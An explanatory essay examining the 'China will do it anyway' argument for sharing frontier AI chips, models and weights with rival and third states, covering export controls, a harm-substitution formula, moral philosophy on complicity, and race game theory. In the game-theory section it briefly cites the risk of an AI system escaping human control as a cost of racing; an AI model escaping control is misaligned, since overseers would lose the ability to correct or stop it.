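# The "China will do it anyway" argument for sharing frontier AI with rival states, and why it is distrusted

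## What is being shared, with whom, and what the argument says

"China will do it anyway" is an argument for sharing the United States' most advanced artificial intelligence with other countries. Its supporters say refusing is pointless because a country that Washington turns away will get much the same technology from China, and China itself will build whatever it cannot buy. Refusing, they say, only means that American firms lose sales and the American government loses influence. The argument is now common in US policy on AI exports. Many people distrust it, mainly because those who make it are often trying to sell or buy something.

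Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time, together with the chips and know-how needed to make them. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run these systems. Governments restrict the trade through export controls, which are laws that ban the sale of listed goods and technology abroad or require a licence for it. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers these controls for AI chips. The argument for sharing depends on a substitution claim, which is that if one supplier refuses, the recipient will get much the same thing from another source.

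### What "sharing" can mean

Sharing can mean anything from a website login to a laboratory's research notes. The forms differ most in how much the supplier can take back afterwards.

Access over the internet is the easiest to withdraw, because the model stays on the supplier's computers and a customer abroad only sends requests and receives answers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026 to cut off every foreign national from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, reported that the Commerce Department lifted the restriction on 30 June, with access to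 return the next day. The order applied existing export law in a new way, to an AI model and to remote use of it. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS, the department's export control bureau, had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export.

Even access through an account can't be fully undone. A developer can train its own model on the answers, a technique known as distillation, and keep that model after the account is cut off. The technology commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists the outputs of American models among the sources that Chinese developers used to train theirs.

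Renting out chips leaves the supplier with more control than selling them. A company that rents compute uses chips in somebody else's data centre, which can cut off its access, although the company keeps whatever it has already trained. A seller can refuse the next shipment and wait for the old chips to fall behind, but it cannot cut off the use of chips it has delivered. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes older BIS advice that put rented compute outside export controls. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule requiring a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The threshold equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips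 Abroad* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) cites a forecast, made before the rule, that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027.

Data centres abroad are harder to classify. An American company may own the building and run the machines, which seems to give it more control than an outright sale would. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, disputed this in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (June 2024). He said a host government could seize the machines. If a quarter of the compute were in Middle Eastern states and they took it, the remaining advantage would be three to one, which he thought was too small. He added that the host could also copy any model running there, and that even if it did neither, the possibility would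 give it leverage. An article from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, written in the last months of the Biden administration, cites Egypt's 1956 seizure of the Suez Canal as a parallel.

American law does try to retain some control over such machines. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that under the November rule, chips already installed abroad can need new authorisation if the operator starts renting them to a restricted customer. In a crisis, the rule's effectiveness depends on whether the host government lets anyone enforce it.

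Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds a copy can run the model without the supplier's help or permission. Some developers publish theirs for anyone to download, and these are called open weights. Nobody can recall weights once they have been published, exported or stolen. Aschenbrenner compared stealing the weights of a system far beyond today's to obtaining a replica of the atomic bomb. He was much less worried about the models of 2024, and said it hardly mattered if somebody stole GPT-4. Weights lose value as newer models appear, so the damage from losing them depends on the model and when they are lost.

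The November rule tightened control over rented compute, which a supplier can cut off, but oddly it also removed model weights from the US control list. Weights had been added by the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced, so removing them may change little in practice. The June order to Anthropic suggests that Commerce is willing to act against a single company by letter where it has no general rule.

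Research secrets, the methods a laboratory uses to get more capability out of the same chips, are the hardest of all to take back once shared. Aschenbrenner estimated that these methods improve by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, which compounds to a factor of ten after two years and a hundred after four. On that estimate, giving away a few years' lead in methods is equivalent to giving away a cluster of chips ten to a hundred times the size of the recipient's own. Unlike weights, methods also carry over to the next model. Patel replied that scientists in different countries often reach the same idea at about the same time, so a secret may give a lead of only months. Aschenbrenner answered that a two-year lead would be decisive, but Patel doubted that the lead would be that long. Neither had a way to settle the question, and much of the disagreement about sharing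 depends on how long the lead would be.

The order matters because the substitution claim is a forecast and could be wrong. If a government allows online access because "China would have supplied it anyway" and China turns out to have nothing comparable, the government can cut off that access, but it cannot take back weights whose export it allowed for the same reason.

### Rival states and third states

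A state is a rival if the supplier's government sees that state's possession of the technology as a threat. For the United States, the main rivals are China and Russia. A third state is one that both Washington and Beijing court, such as the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia. US export law makes a similar distinction by sorting countries into groups. Group D:5 includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026) reports that the UAE moved into Group A:5, alongside close American allies, in July 2026. Two UAE companies may buy advanced chips without a licence until April 2027.

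Some third states worry Washington mainly as transit points. The November rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because the chips might be sent on to other countries. Naharnet's *Trump administration to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm that is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China and also serves Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia.

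The argument takes a different form for each kind of recipient. For a rival state, the argument is that China will soon have comparable chips and models of its own, and that refusing to sell merely gives Chinese manufacturers a captive market in which to improve. Similar reasoning has featured in the debate over selling chips to China itself. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the bureau now reviews applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. Investors' reaction to the November curbs offers some evidence about the argument. Shares in the Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9 per cent on the expectation of more demand for domestic chips, while shares in the Chinese AI developers Minimax and Z.AI fell by more than 6 per cent. One day's trading is thin evidence, but investors seem to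 have thought that the curbs would help China's chip industry and hurt its AI developers for now, and the argument in its usual form leaves out the harm to developers.

When the technology would go to a third state, the argument is that a rival can supply it instead. The usual claim is that the Gulf states will go to China if the United States does not work with them. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, makes this official policy. PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech* quotes its warning that failing to export would be "an unforced error, causing these countries to turn to our rivals." The plan proposes offering chips, models, software and standards as a package to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance", a phrase that Axios (2025) also quoted. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not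 partners* (2025) objects that this leaves the rest of the world with a binary choice between getting everything from America and getting everything from China. A country might instead mix suppliers, wait, or do without the largest systems.

The two forms of the argument need different evidence, because China could become able to equip its own laboratories and still have no chips to spare for Abu Dhabi. The Carnegie article said in late 2024 that China could not make enough leading-edge chips for its own needs and was unlikely to export the few it had. It also warned that this might not last, and that running a finished model may need less advanced chips than training one, so China could become a plausible supplier for everyday use well before it could supply a frontier training cluster.

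The article also sorts American opinion into three strategies. Supporters of control want to keep frontier AI within a small club of allies. Supporters of diffusion want to sell it widely and fast, and they rely most on the claim that buyers will otherwise turn to China. Supporters of leverage take a position between the two and want to trade access for concessions, such as stricter security or a break with the Chinese technology company Huawei. Their strategy works only if the substitution claim is partly false, since a buyer with an equally good Chinese offer has no reason to concede anything.

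### Two arguments that sound similar

"We must build it fast because China will" is an argument about how fast America should work. It assumes that the side that arrives first gains a great deal, which is a strong reason not to help the other side. The official summary of the Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance and later promises to keep adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation. Aschenbrenner also believes in the race, and he wants the laboratories locked down. That China is close behind is therefore not by itself a reason to sell it anything. The argument for selling also needs the premise that selling changes little.

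"Sharing would calm the rivalry" is the argument for giving a rival something to reassure it, so that both sides feel less need to hurry or to cut corners on safety. Sharing is supposed to change the rival's behaviour, whereas under "China will do it anyway" it is supposed to change almost nothing, because the rival would get the technology regardless. The two arguments are hard to reconcile, because an American offer is worth little to Beijing as a concession if China can soon make an equivalent. Showing that China could not soon make one would not refute the case for reassurance, which needs its own evidence about how rivals respond to such offers.

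### Aschenbrenner's suspicion

In the June 2024 interview, Aschenbrenner granted the third-state form of the argument "some merit". He proposed that a narrow coalition of democracies develop AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system able to do any intellectual work a person can) and that a wider group of countries, including dictatorships, share some of the benefits. The UAE could use AI products and run last-generation models, but he opposed placing the largest computing clusters there. He said that American companies had money too, and that the Gulf states were involved only because Americans had invited them.

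Patel asked whether the Gulf rulers would already have leverage if they were excited about AGI and wanted more than last year's model. Aschenbrenner thought not, because the UAE was under export controls, had none of the leading labs and could not easily turn money into progress. The export controls have since loosened considerably, so that part of his answer is out of date.

He gave another reason for being "a little suspicious" of the argument. Several people had told him that, some years earlier, OpenAI's leaders had drawn up a plan to fund and sell AGI by getting the US, Chinese and Russian governments to bid against one another. He found it "eerily familiar" to hear warnings that China would do it if America did not.

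This is hearsay, as he acknowledged. He had not learned of the plan during his time at OpenAI, had not seen the memo, and did not name the people who told him. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, noted that he had heard no denials, which is weak support at best, and added that brainstorming an idea is different from attempting it. Mowshowitz also had an objection to the third-state argument that does not depend on the memo. He argued that China would find data centres in the UAE as insecure as America does and would have to fill them with Chinese chips, so it might well prefer to use those chips at home.

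Even if the story is entirely accurate, it gives a reason to scrutinize the speaker but does not show that the UAE would have stayed away from China. In a bidding war of the kind Aschenbrenner described, "China will get it if you don't" would be true, but only because the seller was prepared to sell to China. A chip salesman can be right about what Huawei will ship next year even if he gains from saying it, and an official with nothing to gain can be wrong. So the argument always raises two separate questions, whether the claim is true and who gains by making it.

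## The argument, premise by premise

Politicians used this argument for arms sales long before anyone applied it to AI. After Hong Kong's police fired British-made tear gas at pro-democracy protesters in 2014, the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, said that the origin of the gas hardly mattered: "They could buy CS gas from the US." The political philosopher James Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the inconsequence argument. On this view, a sale to an oppressive government can be permissible because the people it oppresses end up no worse off than if the seller had refused. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, says in its brief *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) that American arms policy rests on a similar assumption. It adds that the Trump administration relied on this assumption in 2019, when lawmakers voted to suspend arms transfers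 to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

For frontier AI, the argument has five premises:

1. If we refuse, the recipient will get an equivalent from another source.
2. The equivalent will arrive about as soon, work about as well and come in about the same quantity.
3. Our refusal does not change any of that.
4. If the outcome is the same either way, supplying is not wrong.
5. Supplying brings us a gain, such as money, influence or a say over safeguards.

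So we should supply.

Premises 1 to 3 are forecasts that together make up the substitution claim. Premise 4 is a moral principle. The argument also needs premise 5, because even if refusing to sell is pointless, that alone is not a reason to sell.

### Four ways to get an equivalent

The "other source" in premise 1 could be the rival's own industry, a foreign seller, a thief or another firm in the supplier's country. People often switch between these in the same argument, although evidence for one is rarely evidence for the others.

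The claim that a rival will build the technology itself needs evidence from the rival's factories and laboratories. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, says a Chinese developer released a model in June that may match Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity, and reportedly trained it on Chinese-made chips. Both points are second-hand, and even if they are right, they show only that one developer had enough chips for one training run. That is enough for some dangers, such as breaking into foreign networks, which takes only one capable model. But an army or industry that uses AI throughout needs many chips, so the evidence would have to show how many the rival can make.

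Another country can sell frontier AI only if it has chips or models to spare and is willing to export them. The same article reports that Beijing is considering tighter controls on exports of its most advanced models. The article treats this as a mistake that America can exploit by selling more widely, and warns that American restrictions would redirect demand to competitors. But if Beijing keeps its best models at home, a country that Washington turns away can't get those either. It could still download older Chinese models with open weights, so the warning is stronger for everyday AI than for the frontier.

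The buyer must also be willing to switch, which can be difficult. The Stimson Center brief, drawing on earlier research into arms dependence, says the difficulty depends on factors including how threatened the buyer feels, how much it can make for itself, who else sells the item, and whether it can get spare parts, training and maintenance. Rifles are easy to replace because factories all over the world make comparable ones. Very few countries make advanced fighter aircraft, a new type may not work with the buyer's existing equipment, and a quarrel with the old supplier can end the maintenance that keeps older aircraft flying. The brief is a short overview of arms, based on desk research and a few interviews, so it can't show how often such difficulties would stop a buyer of AI chips. Still, switching seems harder for a large training cluster, which is more like a fighter, than for a chatbot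 subscription, which is more like a rifle.

The claim that the rival will steal or copy the technology needs evidence about security. How much the rival gains depends on the method. Stolen weights work as well as the originals immediately, whereas smuggling yields only as many chips as can be moved, and a model trained on another model's answers may be worse than the original. The supplier has some control over this because it can guard its weights and choose its customers. William Reinsch, a trade specialist writing in CSIS's *Export Controls*, calls Saudi Arabia and the UAE "notorious sieves" and expects chips sent there to reach Russia or China through intermediaries. If he is right, a sale to the Gulf is one way China would get the technology, so defending that sale by saying "they will get it anyway" is circular.

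For a single company, the most likely substitute supplier may be a domestic competitor. A sales director who turns away a foreign customer can often expect another American firm to take the order, and could point to that firm's catalogue and prices as evidence. This version of the argument is harder for the government to use, because it can bind all American firms with one rule. But it does apply when officials restrict one company at a time, as Commerce did in its June order to Anthropic.

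### How soon, how good and how many

A customer's preference for the American product is some evidence against premise 2. If the Chinese product were as good, as cheap and as quick to arrive, the customer would have little reason to ask Washington for a licence. Supporters of selling can reply that a slightly worse product is often good enough, and that a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. US export law has a test for this, called foreign availability, which depends on whether a controlled item is available elsewhere in comparable quality and sufficient quantity.

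"About as good" and "about as soon" are matters of degree, and simple arithmetic shows how much they matter. Suppose the recipient's use of the technology does a constant amount of harm, H, each month. If the supplier sells now, the total harm over the next T months is HT.

If the supplier refuses, the recipient gets an equivalent with probability p after a delay of d months. The equivalent has relative quality q, so that q = 0.8 means it does 80 per cent as much harm per month. It does this for the T − d months that remain, which makes the expected harm after a refusal pqH(T − d). Subtracting that from HT gives the harm that supplying adds:

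H[T − pq(T − d)]

Suppose the period is three years (T = 36), with a 90 per cent chance that an equivalent 80 per cent as good arrives after a year. Then pq is 0.72 and T − d is 24, so 17.28 months' worth of harm would have happened anyway. Supplying adds the other 18.72, or 52 per cent of the total. Even if a supplier is right that China will very probably offer something nearly as good within a year, its decision to sell could therefore account for more than half the harm. If an identical product were certain to arrive after one month, supplying would add only one month of harm in 36, or under 3 per cent.

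The table varies the assumptions. All the numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for frontier AI.

| Case | p | q | d (months) | T (months) | Share of the harm that supplying adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely, slightly worse, a year late | 0.9 | 0.8 | 12 | 36 | 52% |
| Certain and identical, a month late | 1 | 1 | 1 | 36 | 2.8% |
| Certain and identical, a year late | 1 | 1 | 12 | 36 | 33% |
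| Likely and slightly worse, no delay | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 36 | 28% |
| As the first case, but half the quantity | 0.9 | 0.4 | 12 | 36 | 76% |
| As the first case, over ten years | 0.9 | 0.8 | 12 | 120 | 35% |
| Certain, more harmful, a month late | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 36 | −17% |

When the substitute is certain and identical, the formula reduces to Hd, so the sale adds exactly the harm done during the delay. Aschenbrenner and Patel were in effect arguing about d when they disagreed over how long a lead in research methods would last.

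A speaker can make the sale look less harmful by choosing a long period and quoting only the percentage. Extending the period from three years to ten cuts the share from 52 to 35 per cent, but the added harm grows from about 19 months' worth to about 42.

In the last row the substitute is worse than the original, perhaps because the other seller asks for no safeguards. Supplying then reduces the harm. This is the most favourable case for sharing, and it depends on evidence that the other seller would be more careless.

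The formula is a rough guide. It treats harm as constant, but AI changes quickly, and a new capability may be most dangerous in its first months, before anyone has built defences. In that case, a one-year delay would prevent more than a third of the harm over a three-year period. The formula also assumes that harm rises in proportion to quality, which often won't be true. A model that is 80 per cent as good at biology might be useless for designing a weapon, or it might work just as well as the better model.

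Another assumption is that the recipient uses only one of the two products. A buyer short of compute may take both American and Chinese chips, so the American chips add to its total instead of replacing Chinese ones. The formula also leaves out uncertainty that time will resolve. A supplier that waits six months can see whether the Chinese product has arrived before deciding whether to sell, while one that has already handed over weights no longer has that choice.

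Finally, H measures only harm. Hospitals, schools and businesses in the recipient country may gain a great deal from the technology, and the supplier gains too. These gains allow a weaker argument, that a supplier should sell when the gains exceed the added harm, even if the substitute is imperfect. In the worked example the gains would have to outweigh almost 19 months of harm, and in the near-perfect case only one month. A government could defend that reasoning, but it would have to put some value on the harm, and "China will do it anyway" is usually a way to avoid that.

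### Whether refusing changes anything

Supporters of AI exports often say that refusing to export would backfire. The American Conservative article argues that export restrictions work for a while but give other countries a strong incentive to develop their own supply, and that new suppliers tend to last. The rise in SMIC's share price after the November curbs fits this view.

The claim that refusing to sell speeds up Chinese chipmakers is a different argument from the one above, and it contradicts premise 3. If it is true, they would have caught up later had Washington sold, so China would not have done it anyway, at least not as soon. A speaker cannot consistently call refusing both pointless and counterproductive for the same product over the same period. Calling it counterproductive may serve the seller better, because that could justify a sale even when a substitute is years away. But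 this claim needs evidence that buying American chips would slow China's own industry, and a government set on self-sufficiency may keep building that industry however much it can import.

Refusing might also make it less likely that another supplier steps in. When critics called for an end to American arms sales to Saudi Arabia after the killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, one answer was that Russia would replace the United States. Prindle Institute's *The Death of Jamal Khashoggi and the Ethics of Arms Deals* replies that the United States is powerful enough to organise a joint ban. That is plausible when the other suppliers are allies, but much less so when the other supplier is China, which has no obvious reason to join a ban aimed at itself. A ban without China would still leave the buyer an alternative.

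How a buyer responds also depends on what the supplier asks for. According to the Stimson Center, a full embargo may force a country to look elsewhere, but narrow conditions are less likely to drive it away. Requiring a Gulf data centre to keep better records of who uses its chips is much less restrictive than banning the sale of the chips. So even if premise 3 were true of a ban, because the buyer would turn to China, it wouldn't follow that the supplier should drop its conditions.

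Selling can change the outcome even when other sellers exist. Christensen points out that an extra seller may lower prices, which lets an oppressive government buy more weapons. With AI chips, the shortage may matter more than the price. If China still has few leading-edge chips to spare, American chips would add to what a third state can get.

### If it makes no difference, is it wrong?

Philosophers have argued for half a century about whether an act is permissible when the first three premises are true. Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003) starts with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover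 notes that people defended British arms sales to South Africa in the same way.

Glover recognises that the excuse would also cover hired killers and torturers, because someone else will always take the job. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* makes the same objection to this defence of arms dealing, since almost anyone who took part in an atrocity could have said that another person would have done it. Most people reject the excuse in those cases. Glover asks whether a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their outcomes, has any grounds to reject it.

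Glover also answers people who say their contribution is too small to matter. He imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of a hundred bowls that hold a hundred beans apiece. No bandit noticeably harms anyone, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that when many small acts add up to a harm, each person is responsible for a share of it, in this case a hundredth. A chip seller who says that one shipment is trivial compared with what the buyer already owns is making the same mistake as the bandits.

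The weapons scientist has a better excuse than the bandits. If one bandit stays at home, his beans stay in the bowls, but if the scientist refuses, another scientist does the same work. Glover thinks the best reply is to point to side effects. The scientist could do something useful instead, which his replacement might not have done. His refusal might influence colleagues who respect him, and it would let him campaign against such weapons without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job and secretly worked slowly, the deceit might spread to the rest of his life. Glover admits that these effects won't always be enough, for example when an obscure scientist has a large family and no other prospects, and he says we should then accept the excuse. So he thinks premise 4 is sometimes true, but that we should accept it only after looking for everything else the decision might change.

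Bernard Williams, in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), thought this gave the wrong answer. His example is George, a chemist in poor health with small children, who can't find work and opposes chemical and biological warfare. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches it. If George refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who would pursue the research more zealously. In the terms of the formula, p is 1, d is 0 and q is greater than 1, so George reduces the harm by accepting.

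Williams distrusted the appeal to side effects. He wrote that the evidence for them is usually weak and that some are so implausible that nobody would believe in them if they didn't support the respectable answer. Under utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that counts happiness, George should take the job. Williams thought this was wrong, and that utilitarians could not defend their position in this case by appealing to side effects.

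Williams's explanation was that people have a special responsibility for their own actions, which they don't have for the actions of others. This idea is incompatible with consequentialism, under which people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent. George's opposition to these weapons is part of what his life is about, and Williams found it absurd to demand that he abandon it because another man's ambitions had changed which choice would have the best consequences. He called that demand an attack on George's integrity.

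Williams did not think that integrity always wins. In his other example, a captain will have twenty captives shot unless a traveller, Jim, shoots one of them, in which case the other nineteen go free. Williams supposed that the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, although he denied that this was obvious. He also remarked that if Jim refused and the captain told him "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying. The same goes for a government that says China has left it no choice but to sell, because the government still makes the decision, even if China's plans may give it a reason to sell.

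Glover discusses this kind of argument as the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's declaration that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. He objects that other people may suffer because we refuse to take part in wrongdoing. He admires the character of those who live by the principle but thinks they can still make the wrong decision.

The disagreement carries over only partly to AI exports. A company or ministry has no life built around a cause, so the argument from integrity applies most directly to the engineers and officials who work there. The excuse is also unusually strong in George's case, because his replacement would do more harm than he would. If an American firm that sells the best chips in the world refused a sale, its replacement would usually do less harm, because its chips would be weaker. Even a strict consequentialist who would send George to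 the laboratory could therefore tell that firm to refuse.

Someone who isn't a consequentialist might reject premise 4 altogether. Christensen observes that many such people still think Jim may shoot, partly because the victim would have died anyway. He then borrows a variation from the philosopher Victor Tadros, in which the soldier means to kill one villager and offers Jim some jelly beans to do it instead. The villager is no worse off if Jim accepts, yet Tadros thinks that accepting is surely wrong. Christensen finds arms exporters somewhat different from Jim, because Jim must kill to get his reward, while the exporter has made his money even if rebels destroy the weapons on arrival. He suggests that such sales may still be wrong as exploitation, because the exporter profits by contributing to misfortune, unlike a funeral director, who profits by relieving it.

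Christensen's main reply, which he thinks consequentialists can accept, is that selling weapons to a regime can inflict an "expressed harm" on its victims. This is in addition to the material harm, which another seller's weapons may have caused anyway. A seller who relies on inconsequence counts only the material harm. The reply probably has less force for AI chips, because most uses of them are not aimed at anybody.

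For the same reason, many AI exports need no excuse. Christensen's *Weapons, Security, & Oppression* accepts that even weapons have a legitimate purpose, because states need them to protect their citizens, but holds that a state that arms an oppressive regime becomes complicit in its crimes. Chips have many more harmless uses than weapons. Premise 4 matters only when the supplier already has good reason to expect harm.

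In those cases the supplier also has to check the facts before it sells. Christensen imagines a seller who has strong evidence that nobody else is offering the same weapons in the same quantity or at the same price, but who sells anyway. Others were in fact offering them, so the sale made no difference, but Christensen says the seller still acted wrongly given what he knew. He also criticises an official who never looks at the evidence and happens to be right, because people buy weapons to affect others, so the claim that a sale will affect nobody needs checking. An official who approves chips for a doubtful customer therefore can't justify the sale by citing a Chinese alternative that nobody looked for until a reporter asked.

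### When every supplier says the same

Suppose that two countries could each supply a buyer, and each would prefer the buyer to go without but expects the other to sell. Both decide that refusing is pointless, so both sell. Their forecasts were correct, but only because both countries acted on them. If neither had, the buyer would have gone without. This may be the most serious objection to premise 4, because it doesn't depend on anyone having misjudged the market.

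Glover, drawing on an argument by the philosopher David Lyons, thinks it doesn't help to ask each supplier what would happen if everyone did the same, because the answer depends on how the act is described. If "the same" means selling to dangerous buyers, the result is terrible. If it means selling to them when another supplier would have done so anyway, the result is no different from that of the single sale. And if the description leaves out how others behave, it may lead to harmful advice. In Glover's example, a state that relies on deterrence asks what would happen if every state disarmed, then disarms alone and is destroyed.

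So the consequentialist reply is that a lone refusal may achieve nothing, and that the suppliers should change one another's expectations. Each could promise to refuse if the other does, provided that each can check whether the other has refused. Glover adds that some choices set off spirals, in which each person who drops out encourages others to do the same, as in a run on a currency. Either a refusal or a sale could start a spiral among suppliers. He concedes that nobody can predict where a spiral will begin or how fast it will move.

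A refusal's influence on others therefore depends a good deal on who refuses. Glover notes that Bertrand Russell could have made an enormous difference by acting differently from everyone else, but that most people don't attract the attention he did. Williams doubted that George's decision would set any precedent, partly because George's role was not public enough. A small chip reseller in Singapore is in George's position, but the United States has allies and companies that watch what it licenses.

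None of this helps if Beijing has decided to equip the Gulf for its own reasons, whatever anyone else does. In that case the forecast that China will sell is true, and the American excuse doesn't cause the outcome. But if Beijing sells mainly because it expects Washington to, each side is reacting to the other, as in a race. Anyone who wants to use the excuse needs to know which case applies. That can't be determined from Chinese export figures alone, because they would look the same either way.

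Fairness becomes relevant once suppliers have agreed to hold back. Glover compares pushing a car uphill with voting. If one person stops pushing, the others have to push harder, but voting doesn't become more of a burden for anyone when a neighbour stays at home. An export ban is more like pushing the car, because a country that keeps selling takes the customers its allies gave up and makes the ban more expensive for them to keep.

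Glover thought that a consequentialist who accepts the excuse in a particular case should sometimes keep quiet about it. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of lecture notes on his paper, explains that people would otherwise use false claims of "no difference" to rationalise all sorts of terrible behaviour. Governments have not followed this advice. The White House, for example, included its own version of the excuse in a published strategy that every other supplier can read.

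### What the supplier gains

A supplier's revenue is the easiest gain to establish, but it goes to the company, while other people bear much of the harm. Economists call this a negative externality, a loss that a deal imposes on someone outside it. So a sale can be profitable without being good for the company's country. Supporters reply that the revenue pays for the next generation of research, and Reinsch, who has worked on export controls in government, agrees that overly strict controls can cripple the industry they are supposed to protect. That is a reason to count some of the revenue as a public gain, but how much depends on what the firm would otherwise have sold to other customers.

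Influence is harder to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If buyers can easily switch to another supplier, the seller has no leverage over them, as the Stimson Center points out about arms sales. So premises 1 and 2 can't be completely true if the gain in premise 5 is supposed to be leverage.

A good reply is that a country may be free to choose between two suppliers at first, but then find it expensive to leave the one it chose once its engineers have learned the software and its companies have built on it. Reinsch compares the case for chip exports made by David Sacks, then the White House AI and crypto czar, with a 1990s argument that if countries were determined to buy encryption, they had better buy American. On this view the first sale matters most, because the seller may keep the customer for years.

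Under this reply, the excuse does get weaker with every later sale. A country that depends on American chips can't switch to China as easily as it could before it bought them, so its threat to switch should count for less when it asks for more. If the threat never seems to weaken, either the country isn't dependent or it is bluffing.

The Stimson brief also finds it odd that officials expect a rival to gain solid influence from its sales when the influence America has gained from its own is of such uncertain value. If Chinese technology would give Beijing no firmer a hold on the Gulf than American weapons have given Washington, losing the sale would do less harm than officials fear. But a cloud service that a whole government runs on may bind a country to its supplier more tightly than a squadron of aircraft does, and it is too early to know.

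Safeguards are the gain that fits best with the substitution claim, because they can make supplying better than refusing even when a substitute is certain. An American operator might refuse dangerous requests or report suspicious customers where a Chinese one would not. This is the situation in the last row of the table and in George's case. The difference in safety has to be real and has to last in the country where the chips end up. Reinsch supports selling American technology widely but thinks Saudi Arabia and the UAE are the wrong places to send it, because he doesn't trust either to keep what it receives.

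Christensen asks people who say that arming an oppressive regime will make their own citizens safer to show that the gain will actually arrive and that no acceptable alternative would provide it. For example, a government that wants influence in the Gulf could ask whether providing online access, which it can withdraw, would gain it nearly as much as supplying a warehouse full of chips.

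## How race reasoning leads to sharing, and where it does not

People who want to sell American AI abroad and people who want to restrict it both say the United States is in a race with China. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Nvidia has called export controls misguided and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for tighter controls because China might otherwise build powerful AI first. Both talk about beating China but recommend opposite policies, so at least one must be assuming something beyond the existence of a race. Two simple games from game theory help show what that assumption is.

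### Two games

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither acts selfishly than if both do. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses this game to set out a view it opposes, that a country should hurry to build AGI before its competitors can. People who hold this view expect AGI to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological lead large enough to dominate everyone else.

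| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| America races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, America gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, America gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. So America should race either way, and the same reasoning applies to China. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

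In this game, "they will do it whatever we do" is true because whoever filled in the table assumed that China would prefer racing in every case. The table therefore can't be evidence that it does.

The payoffs also leave out the dangers of the race itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes several catastrophes more likely, including a preventive war and an AI system that escapes human control, and that the winner would suffer from these too. Suppose that if either country races, there is a probability r of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Racing alone is then worth 4(1 − r) instead of 4, and racing together is worth 2(1 − r) instead of 2. Once r is above a quarter, each country would rather that both held back than race alone. Setting r at one half, which is deliberately high to keep the numbers round, gives this table:

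| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| America races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is an assurance game. Each country now wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races, so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Let p be America's estimate of the probability that China will hold back. On average, America gets 3p by holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, by racing, so it should hold back if p is above 50 per cent. If r is only 0.3, p has to be above 87.5 per cent. In the original prisoner's dilemma, America does better by racing whatever the value of p.

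Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to use their numbers only to rank the outcomes, and nobody has measured r. But the arithmetic shows why two people can agree about the value of winning and still disagree about whether China will race regardless, since they may differ on whether the race is safe enough to be worth winning alone.

Neither game gives America a reason to help China. In both tables, "racing" means only trying to build the technology, whereas the substitution claim holds only if China would succeed. A rival that is certain to try still benefits from every chip it can buy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say the racing view gives a country two priorities, to avoid slowing itself down and to slow its competitors.

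### Fearing the technology and selling it

A speaker who cites a race with China to defend sharing the technology with China has to hold two beliefs that are hard to combine. The first is that the technology is decisive enough to fear, and the second is that China is so sure to get it soon that handing it over would do little harm.

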